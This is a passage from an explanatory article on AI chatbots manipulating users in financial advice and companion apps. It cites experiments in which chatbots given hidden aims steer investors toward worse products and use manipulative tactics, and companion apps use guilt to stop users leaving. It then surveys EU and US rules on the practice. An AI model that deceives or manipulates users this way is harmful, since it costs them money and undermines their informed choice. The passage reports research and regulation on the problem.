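| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Person who works as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. The chatbot could do people a lot of good or a lot of harm, depending on its instructions. It also seems to have been able to identify the better provider, because the same model was right 99% of the time when the researchers asked it directly. The chatbot had more influence than ordinary people in both directions. The comparison with professionals is less certain, since only 200 investors consulted one.

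Already knowing the right answer did little to protect people from bad advice. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did so when a chatbot promoted the worse provider. The chatbot influenced investors without a long relationship, as most sent only a few messages, most commonly just one.

Telling investors about the bank's bonus didn't weaken the chatbot's influence. But the notice didn't say which provider would earn the bank its bonus. A more specific notice, such as "We earn more if you choose Provider A," might have worked better. However, Greubel and colleagues cite research by Salvi and others in which a persuasive chatbot sold more of a sponsored product even when people knew about the sponsorship, so a clearer notice might not fix the problem.

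The stakes were also very small. At the index's average growth, someone who invested everything would lose about 6p by choosing the worse provider, which gave them little reason to check a chatbot's arithmetic. Real fees cost much more. If Ana's $80,000 grew by 7% a year for 20 years, she would have about $309,600, but an extra fee of half a percentage point a year would leave her with about $281,900. She might check more carefully with nearly $28,000 at stake, though a fee sheet would show that cost only as 0.5%.

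### Capability and usual conduct

In all three experiments, the researchers gave the chatbots an aim that could conflict with the user's interests, so the results show what such chatbots can do rather than what ChatGPT or Claude would normally say to Ana. Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated policy conversations. A manipulative tactic appeared in 1.9% of the model's replies when its only task was to help someone decide, 22.3% when it had a secret aim, and 64.5% when it had instructions to manipulate.

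Some evidence about ordinary products comes from companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined what six popular apps said when users tried to leave. About two in five replies used guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or similar tactics. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting for longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, but also made them more inclined to quit the app. A financial firm has more to lose from an angry client than a companion app does, which may discourage it from using these tactics. But if it measures only how many clients stay this month, it won't see the harm until later.

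### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI. The main ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

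The feigned friendship may well count as deceptive, but if it only keeps Ana with a sound robo-advisor that charges $200 a year, the harm is probably too small to be significant. The case would be much stronger if a chatbot used the same tactics to move all her savings into a cryptocurrency. The more expensive fund is harder to classify because its harm is slight in any one year but not in total. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured effects that fall short of significant harm, partly because small harms to many people can add up.

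A second ban covers AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. Fear isn't on that list, but losing a job might count as an economic situation, so the law could protect Ana better if she needed rent money than if she were only frightened.

The Act also requires many systems to tell people that they are talking to AI, but, as Greubel and colleagues point out, this disclosure doesn't reveal whose interests the system serves. European financial law goes further in MiFID II, which requires firms that give investment advice to act in the client's best interests and forbids them to pay staff to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI system to favour a product. They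 also suggest that firms screen out any recommendation for which an equivalent, cheaper product is available, unless the firm can document why the more expensive one suits that client.

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology when interacting with investors. A firm would have had to check whether the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Telling investors about the conflict would not have been enough, and the Bayreuth results give some support to that choice.

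Critics said the definition of the technology was so broad that it could cover a spreadsheet, and that firms might withdraw useful tools to avoid the work of complying. The SEC dropped the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others. A robo-advisor that trained its assistant to make Ana feel guilty about leaving could still breach its existing fiduciary duty. But someone would first have to discover what the assistant had learned to do, whereas the proposal would have required the firm to look for the conflict. The proposal would not have covered the developer of a general chat assistant unless the developer was a broker or an investment adviser.
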